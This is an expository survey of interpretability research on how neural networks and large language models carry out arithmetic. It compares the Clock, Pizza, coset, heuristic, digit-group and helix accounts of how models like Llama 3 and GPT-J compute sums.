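The identities for adding angles require the network to multiply one number's cosine by the other's. Attention heads can do this because they multiply the contents of a position by a weight that depends on the input. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) removed this ability by fixing the attention weights. The network still learned to add, in this case modulo 59, so it must have used another method. They named this method the Pizza and called Nanda and colleagues' procedure the Clock.

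The Pizza also begins with numbers on a circle, but it takes the midpoint between the two. On the clock face, the midpoint between 10 and 5 lies in the direction of 225°, and the midpoint between 1 and 2 lies in the direction of 45°. Both pairs add up to 3, and both midpoints are on the same straight line through the centre. Every pair that adds up to 3 has its midpoint on this line, and every other answer has a line of its own. The network only has to find out which line the midpoint is nearest to, and averaging two points and finding the line takes no multiplication of one input by the other. The two procedures give slightly different scores:

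Clock: cos(w(a + b – c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a – b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b – c))

The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre, which is 0.97 for 1 and 2 but only 0.26 for 10 and 5. It is zero for numbers directly opposite each other. The midpoint of 10 and 4 and the midpoint of 11 and 5 are both at the centre, so they are identical on this circle even though the sums are 2 and 4. With 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, but nearly opposite pairs still cause errors. Adding circles with different frequencies corrects most of these errors. When the researchers limited the network to one circle, it answered 33% of the sums correctly, and with three circles it answered 91% correctly.

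For each circle taken separately, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in this network's logits, and the Clock formula explained 75%. Someone who tested only the Clock formula would have found that it explained most of the variation, even though the network did not use it. In a second network, which had ordinary attention, the logit of the right answer depended much less on the difference between the two numbers being added, as the Clock formula predicts.

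Even that second network may not be a Clock. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) examined Zhong and colleagues' published models and trained 703 networks of each type. In both types, the signals entering the neurons formed the same disc of midpoints, and the neurons responded most strongly to pairs of similar numbers, supposedly a mark of the Pizza. They conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise in practice. However, they base this on what enters the neurons. Zhong and colleagues relied mainly on the networks' outputs, which did differ between the two types. Both groups agree that the networks place numbers on circles at a few frequencies, but they disagree about how a network gets from two points on a circle to their sum. This disagreement matters beyond these small networks because other researchers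 have looked for the Clock in pretrained language models.

### Cosets and the Chinese remainder theorem

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that the Clock and the Pizza are two ways of carrying out a single, more general procedure, which resembles the Chinese remainder theorem.

The numbers 0 to 11 on a clock fall into three groups, called cosets, according to their remainder after division by 3: {0, 3, 6, 9}, {1, 4, 7, 10} and {2, 5, 8, 11}. Division by 4 sorts them into four cosets, one of which is {3, 7, 11}. Adding the remainders of 10 and 5 is enough to find their sum on the clock. For division by 3, the remainders are 1 and 2, which add up to 3 and leave remainder 0, so the answer is in {0, 3, 6, 9}. For division by 4, the remainders are 2 and 1, which add up to 3, so the answer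 is in {3, 7, 11}. The answer is therefore 3, the only number in both cosets.

The Chinese remainder theorem guarantees that when n is a product of numbers that share no factors, as 12 is of 3 and 4, each combination of remainders on division by those numbers belongs to exactly one number below n. Few remainders are needed to identify a number, because every factor is at least 2 and n therefore has at most log₂ n of them.

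A neuron whose activation follows a wave can detect a coset. Modulo 66, a wave of frequency 11 repeats every six numbers, so the neuron has the same activation for 0, 6, 12 and every other multiple of 6. But 59, 67 and 113 are prime, so they can't be divided evenly this way. Modulo 67, the same wave repeats about every 6.09 numbers. The neuron responds most strongly to 0, slightly less to 6 and 61, less again to 12 and 55, and so on until it stops responding. McCracken and colleagues use the term "approximate coset" for the numbers that activate the neuron. Each frequency narrows the answer down to an approximate coset, and adding up the frequencies picks out the one number for which all of them are strong.

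A rough calculation shows why this takes only about log n frequencies. Suppose that any wrong answer has a 50% chance of scoring well at a randomly chosen frequency. After one frequency, about half of the wrong answers are still in the running, after two a quarter, and after m about n/2ᵐ. This falls below 1 once m exceeds log₂ n, which is between 6 and 7 for n = 113. The paper proves a more exact version. If the m frequencies are random and

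m > [2 ln n – 2 ln(2 – 2ρ)] / [ln(π/δ) – 1]

then with probability at least ρ, the right answer beats every other by more than δm, where m is its own score. For n = 113, a 90% chance of a lead of one tenth (ρ = 0.9, δ = 0.1) requires six frequencies. Making n ten times larger adds only about two more.

The number of frequencies in trained networks did grow roughly with log n, for both prime and non-prime n. Networks trained modulo 66 also tended to use frequencies that produce exact cosets, as expected if they were approximating the theorem. The exception is networks with a single hidden layer that receive the numbers as plain codes, without first learning coordinates for them. These use all of the roughly n/2 available frequencies, and McCracken and colleagues do not know why.

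Their procedure covers both the Clock and the Pizza partly because it leaves out the step where they differ, which is how a network combines the two inputs. It is therefore better evidence that the networks share a strategy than a mechanism.

### Networks that compose permutations

A similar dispute concerns networks that learn to combine permutations. A permutation is a rearrangement of objects; five books on a shelf, for example, have 120 permutations. The network receives two permutations and must name the single permutation that has the same effect as doing one and then the other. Unlike in addition, the order matters.

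Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed a method from representation theory, a branch of mathematics that describes permutations and similar objects by matrices, or square grids of numbers. Multiplying the matrices of two permutations gives the matrix of their combination. According to Chughtai and colleagues, the network works as follows:

1. It looks up the matrices for permutations a and b.
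2. It multiplies them.
3. For each candidate c, it multiplies the result by the matrix that undoes c and adds up the numbers on the diagonal. This total is largest when c is right, because undoing c then puts every object back in its place.

The Clock is a special case in which the matrices are rotations and the diagonal adds up to 2cos(w(a + b – c)). The same kind of evidence had supported the Clock. The predicted diagonal sums for two sets of matrices explained 85% of the variation in the logits, and ablating the part of the neurons' activations that matched the larger product matrix made the loss worse than guessing.

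In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment and found no sign of matrix multiplication, except with matrices that consist of a single number. They found neurons that detect cosets. For permutations, one kind of coset contains every permutation that moves an object from one particular place to another. Power and colleagues had already noticed clusters of cosets in the output weights of such a network.

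One neuron tests whether the combination moves the object in place 5 to place 1. The first permutation moves that object to some intermediate place, and the second moves some object into place 1. The test succeeds only if these are the same place. The neuron gives each possible place a value and adds the two values that apply:

| Place | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value if the first permutation moves the object from 5 to here | –4 | –2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
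| Value if the second permutation moves the object from here to 1 | 4 | 2 | 0 | –2 | –4 |

If both places are 2, the sum is –2 + 2 = 0. If they differ, the sum is never 0. The neuron outputs only positive sums, so other neurons with the opposite values detect the negative ones. Twenty-five such tests, one for each pair of places, identify any of the 120 permutations.

Under this account, the network uses only whether a sum is zero, so letting neurons output negative sums as positive ones should improve it. Stander and colleagues made this change in 128 trained networks. Accuracy stayed at 100%, and the average loss fell from about two millionths to less than a trillionth. Reversing the sign of one permutation's values reduced accuracy to 0%, while reversing the signs for both permutations had no effect. Stander and colleagues also proved that a network that counts shared cosets will produce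 logits that correlate with the diagonal totals, so those correlations could not show that the network multiplied matrices.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that both accounts describe individual neurons correctly but leave out how the neurons work together. In their own account, the matrices shuffle a small fixed set of points among themselves, which explains why the neurons match both descriptions. They tested explanations by turning each one into a program that guarantees a minimum accuracy without trying every pair of permutations. All 100 of their networks were perfectly accurate, but the program based on the coset account guaranteed only 0% accuracy for each. The program based on their own account guaranteed at least 95% for 45 networks, in about a third of the time needed to check every pair, but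 nothing useful for roughly half. A failed guarantee is weak evidence against an explanation, since the program may have been too cautious. They also repeated the interventions of Stander and colleagues on a network for which the coset account cannot hold, and got results in the same direction.

These papers did not settle the disagreement. *Math for AI safety* (2026) says that such networks learn algorithms from representation theory, and lists as an open problem why different training runs produce different sets of matrices. McCracken and colleagues favor the coset explanation and conjecture that approximate cosets occur in all networks trained on tasks of this type.

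Researchers could expose a shortcut by finding inputs on which it gave the wrong answer. They cannot use behavioural tests to distinguish the methods proposed here, because every one gives the correct answer for all 14,400 pairs of permutations. Researchers also picked the wrong method from internal measurements when two methods predicted similar activations. A network can therefore have learned the true rule while researchers are mistaken about how the network applies it.

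## Arithmetic in Llama 3: neurons that match number patterns

The small networks were trained only on modular addition, while large language models learn arithmetic as a by-product of predicting ordinary text. Nikankin and colleagues examined how four large models answer simple arithmetic questions: Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B, and two older open models, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. They found no general procedure like the ones in the small networks and concluded that the models rely on a "bag of heuristics".

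Each question had the same four-token form as "226 – 68 =". Both numbers lay between 0 and 300, and the answer had to be a single token, so the model produced it in one step without any working. Division kept only the whole part of the result, so 45 ÷ 4 is 11. The models' accuracy varied widely:

| Model | Addition | Subtraction | Multiplication | Division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 97% | 96% | 84% | 92% |
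| Llama 3 70B | 97% | 99% | 99% | 73% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 30% | 4% | 27% | 75% |
| GPT-J | 23% | 9% | 46% | 64% |

The two older models look better at division than they are, because the answer to half of the division questions is 0.

### The arithmetic circuit

To find the components that matter, the researchers applied activation patching to 100 correctly answered questions for each operator. For a component patched from "21 + 17 =" into "226 – 68 =", they calculated

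effect = ½ × [ (P\*(38) – P(38)) / P(38) + (P(158) – P\*(158)) / P\*(158) ]

where P is a probability before patching and P\* the same probability afterwards. Suppose that patching raises the probability of 38 from 0.01 to 0.03 and lowers that of 158 from 0.9 to 0.6. The effect is then ½ × (2 + 0.5) = 1.25. Because the measure uses relative changes, tripling a tiny probability counts for more than removing a third of a large one. This did not distort the results much, since the same measure applied to logits picked out the same components.

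The resulting circuit in Llama 3 8B contains the MLP layers and a few attention heads (six each for addition, subtraction and division, and 20 for multiplication). Three of the heads are used for all four operators, and each reads a different token before the equals sign. When the researchers stopped earlier tokens from influencing the positions that these heads read, the circuit worked as well as before. Each of these heads therefore passes on information about a single token, and the model combines the two numbers only at the equals sign. The circuit's faithfulness averaged 0.96 and was lowest for multiplication, at 0.90.

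The heads deliver information that already includes some properties of each number. In the first MLP layer, one neuron responds to numbers near 17 or 170, another to numbers above 100, and another to numbers that end in 8. Later neurons can use these properties.

Since their probes had found the answer only from layer 16 onwards, the researchers looked for the calculation in the MLP neurons of the last 16 layers. Few of these neurons had much effect when patched individually. When the researchers kept only the 200 most influential neurons in each layer, about 1.5% of the total, and set the others to their average activations, the circuit still reached high faithfulness. The important neurons partly depend on the operator. Of all the neurons in the top sets for two operators, an average of 54% were in both.

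### Keys, values and types of heuristic

Nikankin and colleagues describe each neuron as a key and a value. The key is the weights that determine which inputs activate the neuron, and the value is the neuron's fixed vector. They plotted each neuron's activation for every pair of numbers to see what its key detects. They examined the values with the logit lens, a technique that treats a vector from inside the network as if it were the final one and calculates which tokens it would make more likely.

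One neuron in layer 24 is strongly active for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and its value raises the logits of the numbers in that range. The researchers inspected many such plots and defined five types of heuristic:

| Type | Condition | Example from Llama 3 8B | Some of the answers it raises most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range | A number lies in an interval | Sum between 240 and 270 | 254, 255, 253 |
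| Modulo | A number leaves a certain remainder | Difference divisible by 8 | 192, 384, 288 |
| Digit pattern | Certain digits have certain values | Sum with 6 as its tens digit | 164, 163, 464 |
| Identical operands | Both numbers are the same | Subtracting a number from itself | 0 |
| Multiple results | The answer is one of two to four unrelated numbers (division only) | Quotient of 1, 2, 7 or 8 | 8, 7 |

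The first three types can apply to either number in the question or to the result. Many of the rules rest on facts of arithmetic, so they are not shortcuts. For example, one multiplication neuron responds when either number is divisible by 13, and it makes the answers 585, 936 and 546, all multiples of 13, more likely.

A direct heuristic depends on both numbers and raises the logits of suitable answers, as the neuron for results between 150 and 180 does. An indirect heuristic depends on only one number and usually provides information for later layers. For example, one neuron in layer 16 responds when the first number is at most 50. The answers whose logits it raises most include 922, 169 and 322, which have no obvious connection to that condition.

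### How the neurons got their labels

An automated procedure then tested every important neuron against every heuristic. One heuristic, for example, covers subtractions with a result from 150 to 180, and 4,216 subtractions in the study fit it. To test a neuron for this heuristic, the procedure took the 4,216 subtractions for which the neuron contributed most to the right answer, and labeled the neuron with the heuristic if more than 60% of them fit. For indirect heuristics, it ranked the problems by the neuron's activation alone. A neuron could have several labels, and 91% of the 3,200 top neurons for each operator received at least one.

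This figure depends on categories that people chose after looking at the plots, as Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge. A neuron might respond to a property outside those categories and only approximately to the one in its label. The threshold of 0.6 is also much easier to reach for broad rules than for narrow ones. A neuron that was active at random would score about 0.09 for "result between 150 and 180", because only 9% of the subtractions fit. But it would score 0.56 for "second number between 0 and 100", so even a slight preference for small numbers would be enough for that label. Each neuron also had many rules it could match, including 83 remainder rules for each number in the question and another 83 for the result. The researchers chose the threshold after estimating by hand how many wrong labels different thresholds produced.

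### Adding up the evidence for 158

An invented example shows how imprecise rules can produce a precise answer. Suppose that three neurons are active for "226 – 68 =". Their rules are "result between 150 and 180", "result ends in 8" and "result between 130 and 165". The first two together leave 158, 168 and 178, and the third leaves only 158. The network doesn't eliminate candidates one by one, however. Each neuron adds to the logits of the answers that fit its rule, here by one point:

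| Candidate | Between 150 and 180 | Ends in 8 | Between 130 and 165 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 148 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 157 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 158 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 168 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 178 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

The right answer, 158, leads by only one point, which makes it about 2.7 times as probable as any one of its closest rivals. There are 19 of these rivals, each with a total of 2, and together they would be about seven times as probable as 158. A model therefore needs many more rules, or stronger ones, to answer with confidence. Because the neurons' contributions are added together, 158 may still come first if one neuron fails to respond.

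A neuron could detect that the result of a subtraction falls in a certain range before the model has computed the exact answer, because a rough estimate from the sizes of the two numbers is enough. Detecting the result's last digit is harder, because it depends on the last digits of both numbers. Nikankin and colleagues establish what the neurons respond to and which answers they make more likely, but not how the network combines the two numbers to activate them. The rival account of addition on a helix is an attempt to explain that step.

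### Removing the neurons

A neuron labelled by its activations may not affect the answer in the way its label suggests. In a first experiment, the researchers ablated all the neurons for one heuristic at a time by setting their activations to zero. They tested the model on 100 questions that fitted the heuristic and 100 that did not, all of which it had previously answered correctly. Accuracy on the fitting questions fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, and usually fell less on the others.

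Nikankin and colleagues give two reasons why accuracy did not collapse, as it should have if each question depended on one heuristic. Some neurons respond to only part of the questions that their label covers, so removing them does not affect the rest. Most questions also activate several kinds of heuristic, and those that remain still favour the right answer.

In the second experiment, the researchers therefore chose which neurons to ablate based on the question. For "226 – 68 =", they would find every heuristic that fits 226, 68 or the answer, 158, and ablate the neurons that best match those heuristics. This reduced accuracy much more than ablating the same number of neurons from heuristics that did not fit. The difference appeared in all four models and was larger in the two Llama models than in the older ones.

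These experiments are good evidence that the labelled neurons produce the answers, and that the labels predict which neurons matter for which question. They are weaker evidence that no systematic procedure organises the neurons. The researchers used the right answer to choose which neurons to remove, and the labels for direct heuristics already reflect how strongly a neuron raises that answer. Removing the neurons that write "158" would also damage a model that had calculated 158 by a single systematic procedure.

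### Errors and training history

A bag of heuristics could fail on a question because no rule covers it, or because the rules that cover it contribute too little. Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 questions that Llama 3 8B answered correctly with 50 that it got wrong. The questions it got wrong had slightly more matching neurons on average, so missing rules were not the cause. But those neurons contributed somewhat less in total to the right answer, either because they responded weakly or because their values did not raise that answer much.

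The difference was small, and the comparison leaves out the neurons' contributions to the wrong answer. These matter as much as their contributions to the right one, because a model answers wrongly when some other number has a higher logit.

The researchers also examined how the heuristics develop, using versions of Pythia-6.9B saved during training. They started at step 23,000, the earliest saved version that was reasonably good at arithmetic, and continued to the end at step 143,000. The final heuristic neurons appeared gradually. At each stage, the neurons that would survive to the end accounted for an average of 79% of what all the heuristics contributed. Ablating 25 matching neurons per layer reduced accuracy to almost zero at every stage, which makes it unlikely that a separate mechanism was producing the answers.

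The modular addition networks of Nanda and colleagues, by contrast, first memorised answers and later replaced them with a general circuit. Pythia showed no such replacement, but a different mechanism could have formed and disappeared before step 23,000. The tests also used only questions that Pythia answered correctly, and even the fully trained model got just 30% of additions and 4% of subtractions right. Pythia's training history may not apply to Llama 3, which answers nearly all of these questions correctly.

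The restriction to correct answers affects the main results less for addition and subtraction, at least in the Llama models, than for multiplication, where Llama 3 8B was wrong on 16% of the questions.

### Neither an algorithm nor stored answers

Nikankin and colleagues reject memorisation because the important neurons respond to patterns rather than individual questions. A neuron for sums from 240 to 270 covers 7,936 of the 90,601 additions in the study, and it would help with a pair of numbers the model had never encountered, which a store of separate answers could not do. The model's accuracy alone would not rule out memorisation, because its training text may well contain most sums of numbers up to 300.

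"Arithmetic Without Algorithms" rejects the idea that Llama 3 uses an algorithm, because the study found many separate rules and no sequence of steps that applies to every question. It also cites the model's errors, since a true algorithm would always work, but this argument is weaker because a network could carry out a general procedure imprecisely. The networks that learned modular addition also added up approximate signals, one for each frequency, but they produced every signal by the same operation on the same kind of internal quantity. The rules in Llama 3 have no such common form. They concern ranges, remainders, digits and special cases, and a rule for one range may be reliable while the rule for a neighbouring range is not.

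The researchers place the model between the two possibilities and describe its method as a combination of many memorised rules. In *Language Models Are Symbolic Learners in Arithmetic*, Deng et al. similarly concluded that language models learning multiplication start with simple links between a few symbols and add more complicated ones later, without learning the general method. A network trained on the board game Othello also seems to choose legal moves using many local rules.

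### Separate neurons for separate digits

Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) argue in *Modular Arithmetic* that Llama 3 8B uses separate groups of neurons to produce the units, tens and hundreds digits of an answer, all at the same time. This partly resembles how pupils usually add long numbers, working one column at a time from right to left and carrying a 1 whenever a column reaches ten. "Modular" in the title refers to separate modules, not to remainders.

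They gave the model additions of three-digit numbers in which no column reached ten, and looked for neurons whose activation depended on the digits in one column. They then copied the activations of one group from a second question into the first. In their example, the model calculates 347 + 231 = 578. If the units neurons receive their activations from 261 + 512 = 773, the answer should change to 573. These are the results for Llama 3 8B:

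| Group replaced | Rise in the probability of the intended answer | Questions where the model switched to it |
|---|---|---|
| Units | 31 points | 51% |
| Tens | 23 points | 33% |
| Hundreds | 46 points | 68.5% |

Other combinations of digits gained much less, although replacing the units neurons also changed the tens digit fairly often. On average, the three groups contain about 60% of the neurons in each layer, compared with the 1.5% that sufficed for Nikankin and colleagues.

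Baeumel and colleagues suggest that the heuristics may partly be fragments of these groups. Among the neurons most sensitive to one column, they found one in the units group that responds to even results and one in the hundreds group that responds to results from 900 to 999. If most neurons fit this scheme, the heuristics are more organized than the term "bag of heuristics" implies. But the researchers call their comparison preliminary, and some known heuristics do not fit. Divisibility by 8 depends on a number's last three digits, and a range from 150 to 180 involves both the hundreds and the tens.

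The digit groups also don't carry from one column to the next, as the school method does. When the researchers replaced the units activations for 347 + 231 with those for 347 + 415, where 7 + 5 makes 12, the answer shifted mainly towards 572. If the units neurons had also passed on the carried 1, it would have shifted towards 582. Since the model gets nearly all ordinary additions right, some other part of it must handle carrying.

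Several researchers have looked for an internal variable that records the carried 1. *MIB* (2025), a set of standard tests for methods of examining networks, describes how to check for one. The sum 17 + 25 = 42 involves a carry, while 30 + 47 = 77 does not. If a model has such a variable, copying its value from the second sum into the first should change the answer from 42 to 32.

Even a successful copy would not be conclusive. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that a common method for finding such variables can construct one that the model does not use. For example, one pattern in a model's activations might distinguish sums that need a carry from those that do not, and a change elsewhere in the activations might raise any answer by ten. The method can join the two, so that copying the carry pattern raises the answer by ten, although the model never connects them.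 Sutter and colleagues found false variables of this kind in two-digit addition. Nikankin and colleagues avoid this particular problem because they switch off individual neurons and do not search for combinations.

The way a model reads numbers may also affect the method it learns. Nikankin and colleagues point out that people do arithmetic by separating the digits, which Llama 3 does not do for numbers below 1,000. Google's Gemma 2 9B reads and writes one digit at a time, so to answer 347 + 231 it first has to produce only the 5 in 578. At that step, Baeumel and colleagues found a large group of neurons for the hundreds, a smaller group for the tens that is active in only a few layers, and none for the units. Such a model has an easier task at each step, and results for Llama 3 may not apply to it.

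*Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) reports that a small transformer trained only on multiplication, with spaces between the digits, does develop an internal record of the carried number. The paper attributes the difference from large language models to those models' training data, which never required them to carry systematically. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) notes that how large language models do arithmetic is still unsettled, with some researchers emphasising heuristics and others more structured mechanisms.

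### Symbols, word problems and code

A heuristic neuron might depend on the exact form "226 – 68 =". The model would then need other neurons for the same subtraction written in a sentence. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* tested this in Llama 3 8B and two smaller Llama models with 3 billion and 1 billion weights. The researchers wrote the same calculations as symbols, short word problems and Python code. They identified the most important neurons for each format, then kept those that appeared in all three lists.

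The overlap was greatest among the top 50 to 100 neurons per layer and declined as the lists grew longer, so the formats share a core of important neurons and differ more in the less important ones. Ablating the shared neurons severely reduced performance in every format, while ablating the same number of random neurons had little effect. For addition and subtraction, the shared neurons alone gave nearly full performance once the lists contained about 100 to 500 neurons per layer. The test ablated only the last stage of the calculation, so this result applies only to that stage.

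The researchers next collected calculations that the model got right in another format but wrong when written in symbols. They copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. With lists of about 50 neurons per layer, this corrected over 97% of the failed additions and subtractions and 80% to 85% of the failed multiplications. It also corrected about 90% of the failed divisions when the activations came from word problems, but the results were less consistent when they came from code. Copying the activations of random neurons corrected almost none of the failures.

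The paper concludes that most such failures occur because the same neurons are in a different state, not because the model uses a different circuit. The repairs are better evidence that the neurons' state differs than that the circuit is the same. By layer 16, activations from a successful run contain much of the right answer, so copying them into a failed run supplies the result that run did not reach. The experiment shows that the rest of the network can use these neurons' output in either format, but not why the neurons were in the wrong state. The cause may be earlier components that do depend on the format.

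The researchers also applied the labelling procedure of Nikankin and colleagues to the shared neurons, once for each format. They grouped the labels into families, such as "range of the result" or "remainder of one of the numbers". For Llama 3 8B, they compared the families in two ways:

| Operator | Same families in all three formats | Same families expected by chance | Average overlap between two formats |
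|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 53.9% | 5.2% | 0.83 |
| Subtraction | 23.5% | 0.9% | 0.73 |
| Multiplication | 20.1% | 2.4% | 0.76 |
| Division | 24.8% | 2.1% | 0.67 |

On average, only 30.6% of the neurons kept exactly the same set of families, and in the smaller models the averages were 23% and 17%. This is a strict standard, because a neuron can belong to several families. A neuron with the families "range of the result" and "digits of the result" for symbols but only the first for code fails the exact comparison, although the overlap is 0.5. A neuron whose score slips from 0.61 to 0.59 also loses a label, though its behaviour hardly changes. The overlap figures are high partly because some families are very common. For multiplication, even randomly reassigned labels would overlap by 0.57.

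The same neurons therefore perform much of the arithmetic in all three formats, although many of them do not follow exactly the same rule in each. Even so, a rule in a bag of heuristics, such as "result between 150 and 180", can cover a narrow range of numbers and still apply whether they come from an equation, a story or a program. Such reuse across formats is one thing people expect from an abstraction, and here it occurs without a single procedure that covers all numbers.

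For this to work, earlier layers must turn different texts into a common form. *Can LLMs Reason Abstractly Over Math Word Problems Without CoT?* (Cheng, Cao and colleagues, 2025) reports evidence of such a step in Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models. The models first worked out which calculation a word problem required, then carried it out. When they had to answer immediately, most of their errors came from the calculation.

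Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, support the reuse across formats with a different method and five models. The models used similar circuits to calculate "2 * 1 + 3" and "two times one plus three", but a different circuit to spell out "2 * 1 + 3" in words. The circuit thus depended more on the task than on how the numbers were written. These circuits consist of connections between attention heads and whole MLP layers, so they cannot show whether the individual neurons were the same.

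Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *Same Task, Different Circuits*, gave three vision-language models five tasks, including arithmetic, as both text and images. On average, the two versions shared only 18% of their important components. The components that produced the answer overlapped by 38%, yet the researchers could swap them between versions with little loss in performance. The components that processed the image or text of the problem were not interchangeable. A model can therefore carry out similar functions with different neurons, and the sharing among symbols, word problems and code may depend on all three being text.

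## Addition described as a helix or as parallel pathways

Nikankin and colleagues found neurons in Llama 3 that respond to properties of a sum, such as its range or last digit, but they did not explain how the model gets from two numbers to those properties. Two other accounts of addition offer possible explanations. In one, the model represents numbers as points on a helix and adds them by adding angles. In the other, it estimates the size of the answer, works out the last digit separately, and combines the two.

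### Waves in GPT-2

The helix account builds on work by Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*. They fine-tuned GPT-2-XL, a 48-layer language model, on sums of numbers up to 260 until it got 99.7% of unseen questions right. They then used the logit lens to calculate the top-ranked answer at each layer. Between layers 20 and 30, that answer was usually wrong but often within 10 of the right one, and later layers corrected it.

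For "Put together 15 and 93", some components raised the logits of all numbers near 108. Others raised the logits of all numbers that leave the same remainder as 108 when divided by a particular number. MLP layer 33, for example, favoured even numbers. Both patterns are waves along the number line. A wave with a period of 2 peaks at every second number, while one with a period of several hundred has a single broad peak. A "Fourier feature" is a part of the model's activations that follows such a wave. The five strongest waves, added together, were enough to pick out 108.

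Removing the long waves from the attention heads' output did not reduce accuracy, nor did removing the short waves from the MLP layers' output. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the MLP layers mainly estimate the answer's size and the attention heads mainly work out remainders.

When trained on addition from scratch, the same network was less accurate and showed no sign of Fourier features. It reached perfect test accuracy once the researchers gave it the number codes of a pretrained model, so the useful Fourier features had come from ordinary text. This result may depend on the set-up. According to *Convergent Evolution* (2026), whether a model trained only on addition develops Fourier features depends on how its text is cut into tokens. When each number is a single token, several strategies work, and the codes the model learns vary with the training algorithm.

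### Numbers on a helix

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) tested GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B (a later version of Llama 3 8B) on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, without fine-tuning the models. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia 77.2% and Llama 98.0%. GPT-J and Pythia had done far worse in the experiments of Nikankin and colleagues, which used larger numbers and a different prompt.

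Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that a model's vector for the number a is approximately

vector for a = C × [a, cos(360°a/2), sin(360°a/2), cos(360°a/5), sin(360°a/5), cos(360°a/10), sin(360°a/10), cos(360°a/100), sin(360°a/100)]

The nine values in brackets give the number's position along a line and around four circles, with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. C is a matrix, fitted to the model's activations, that converts the nine values into a full-length vector (4,096 numbers in GPT-J). With only one circle, counting upwards would trace a helix, moving around the circle and along the line at the same time. The researchers also call the four-circle version a helix.

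To add two numbers, the model would add their angles on each circle, as in the Clock procedure for modular addition. Here is 36 + 59 on two of the circles:

| Circle | Angle of 36 | Angle of 59 | Sum of the angles | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Period 10 (36° per unit) | 216° | 324° | 540°, the same as 180° | The answer ends in 5 |
| Period 100 (3.6° per unit) | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | The answer is 95, or 95 plus a multiple of 100 |

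In theory, the second circle is enough to find 95 among the numbers below 100. But 94 and 96 are only 3.6° away on it, so the model would also need the other circles, just as the modular addition networks needed several frequencies. With the same cosine scores and equal weights, the candidates compare as follows:

| Candidate | Period 2 | Period 5 | Period 10 | Period 100 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
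| 85 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 3.81 |
| 94 | –1.00 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.12 |
| 95 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| 96 | –1.00 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.12 |
| 105 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 3.81 |

The closest competing answers are exactly 10 away from the correct one, and GPT-J's errors were often of that size. Of its wrong numerical answers, 45.7% were 10 too low and 27.9% were 10 too high. Forgetting to carry a 1 would also make an answer 10 too low, but only when the last digits add up to 10 or more, and Kantamneni and Tegmark found that these errors were no more common in such sums. They attribute the errors to the later step in which the model converts the helix into an answer. The numbers 95 and 195 have the same angles on all four circles, so only the line distinguishes them.

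A model could in principle add numbers along the line alone. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a line that closely matched GPT-J's number vectors (R² = 0.997), but adding along it gave the right answer for fewer than 20% of the sums up to 100, while GPT-J itself got over 80% right. The circles may therefore make the model less sensitive to small inaccuracies in its number vectors.

### Evidence from patching

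A formula can fit a model's activations without describing anything the model uses. Kantamneni and Tegmark therefore ran GPT-J on a question with the wrong first number and replaced the vector for that number with the helix's approximation of the right one. They measured how much this raised the logit of the right answer, and compared it with patching in the model's own vector or other approximations of about the same size:

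| What they patched in | Rise in the logit of the right answer |
|---|---|
| The model's full vector | 8.34 |
| Helix | 7.21 |
| Circles without the line | 6.83 |
| PCA | 6.13 |
| Polynomial | 3.09 |

Principal component analysis (PCA) is a standard method that keeps the directions in which the vectors vary most. The helix recovered 86% of the full effect and PCA 73%, so the helix captured more of what GPT-J uses for addition. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no effect, so the result was not due to a formula flexible enough to fit anything.

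The helix did worse than PCA when GPT-J had to multiply by 1.5, divide by 5 and drop the remainder, or solve x – a = 0. GPT-J's number vectors must therefore contain useful information that the helix leaves out.

### Four stages in GPT-J

By patching individual components, Kantamneni and Tegmark divided GPT-J's addition into four stages:

1. The model represents each number as a helix at that number's own position.
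2. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy both helices to the last position.
3. MLP layers 14 to 18 use them to produce a helix for the sum.
4. MLP layers 19 to 27 read this helix and raise the logit of the answer.

About 1% of the neurons were enough for GPT-J to answer 80% of the questions correctly. The inputs to these neurons mostly rose and fell with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. When the researchers replaced those inputs with fitted waves, the neurons kept roughly 75% of their performance.

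The addition happens in the third stage. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the MLP layers use the Clock's trigonometric identities, but they could not find that calculation in the model. The Pizza procedure also starts from numbers on circles, and Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues doubt that even small networks trained on modular addition use the Clock. The evidence that GPT-J produces a helix for the answer is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it uses the Clock to do so.

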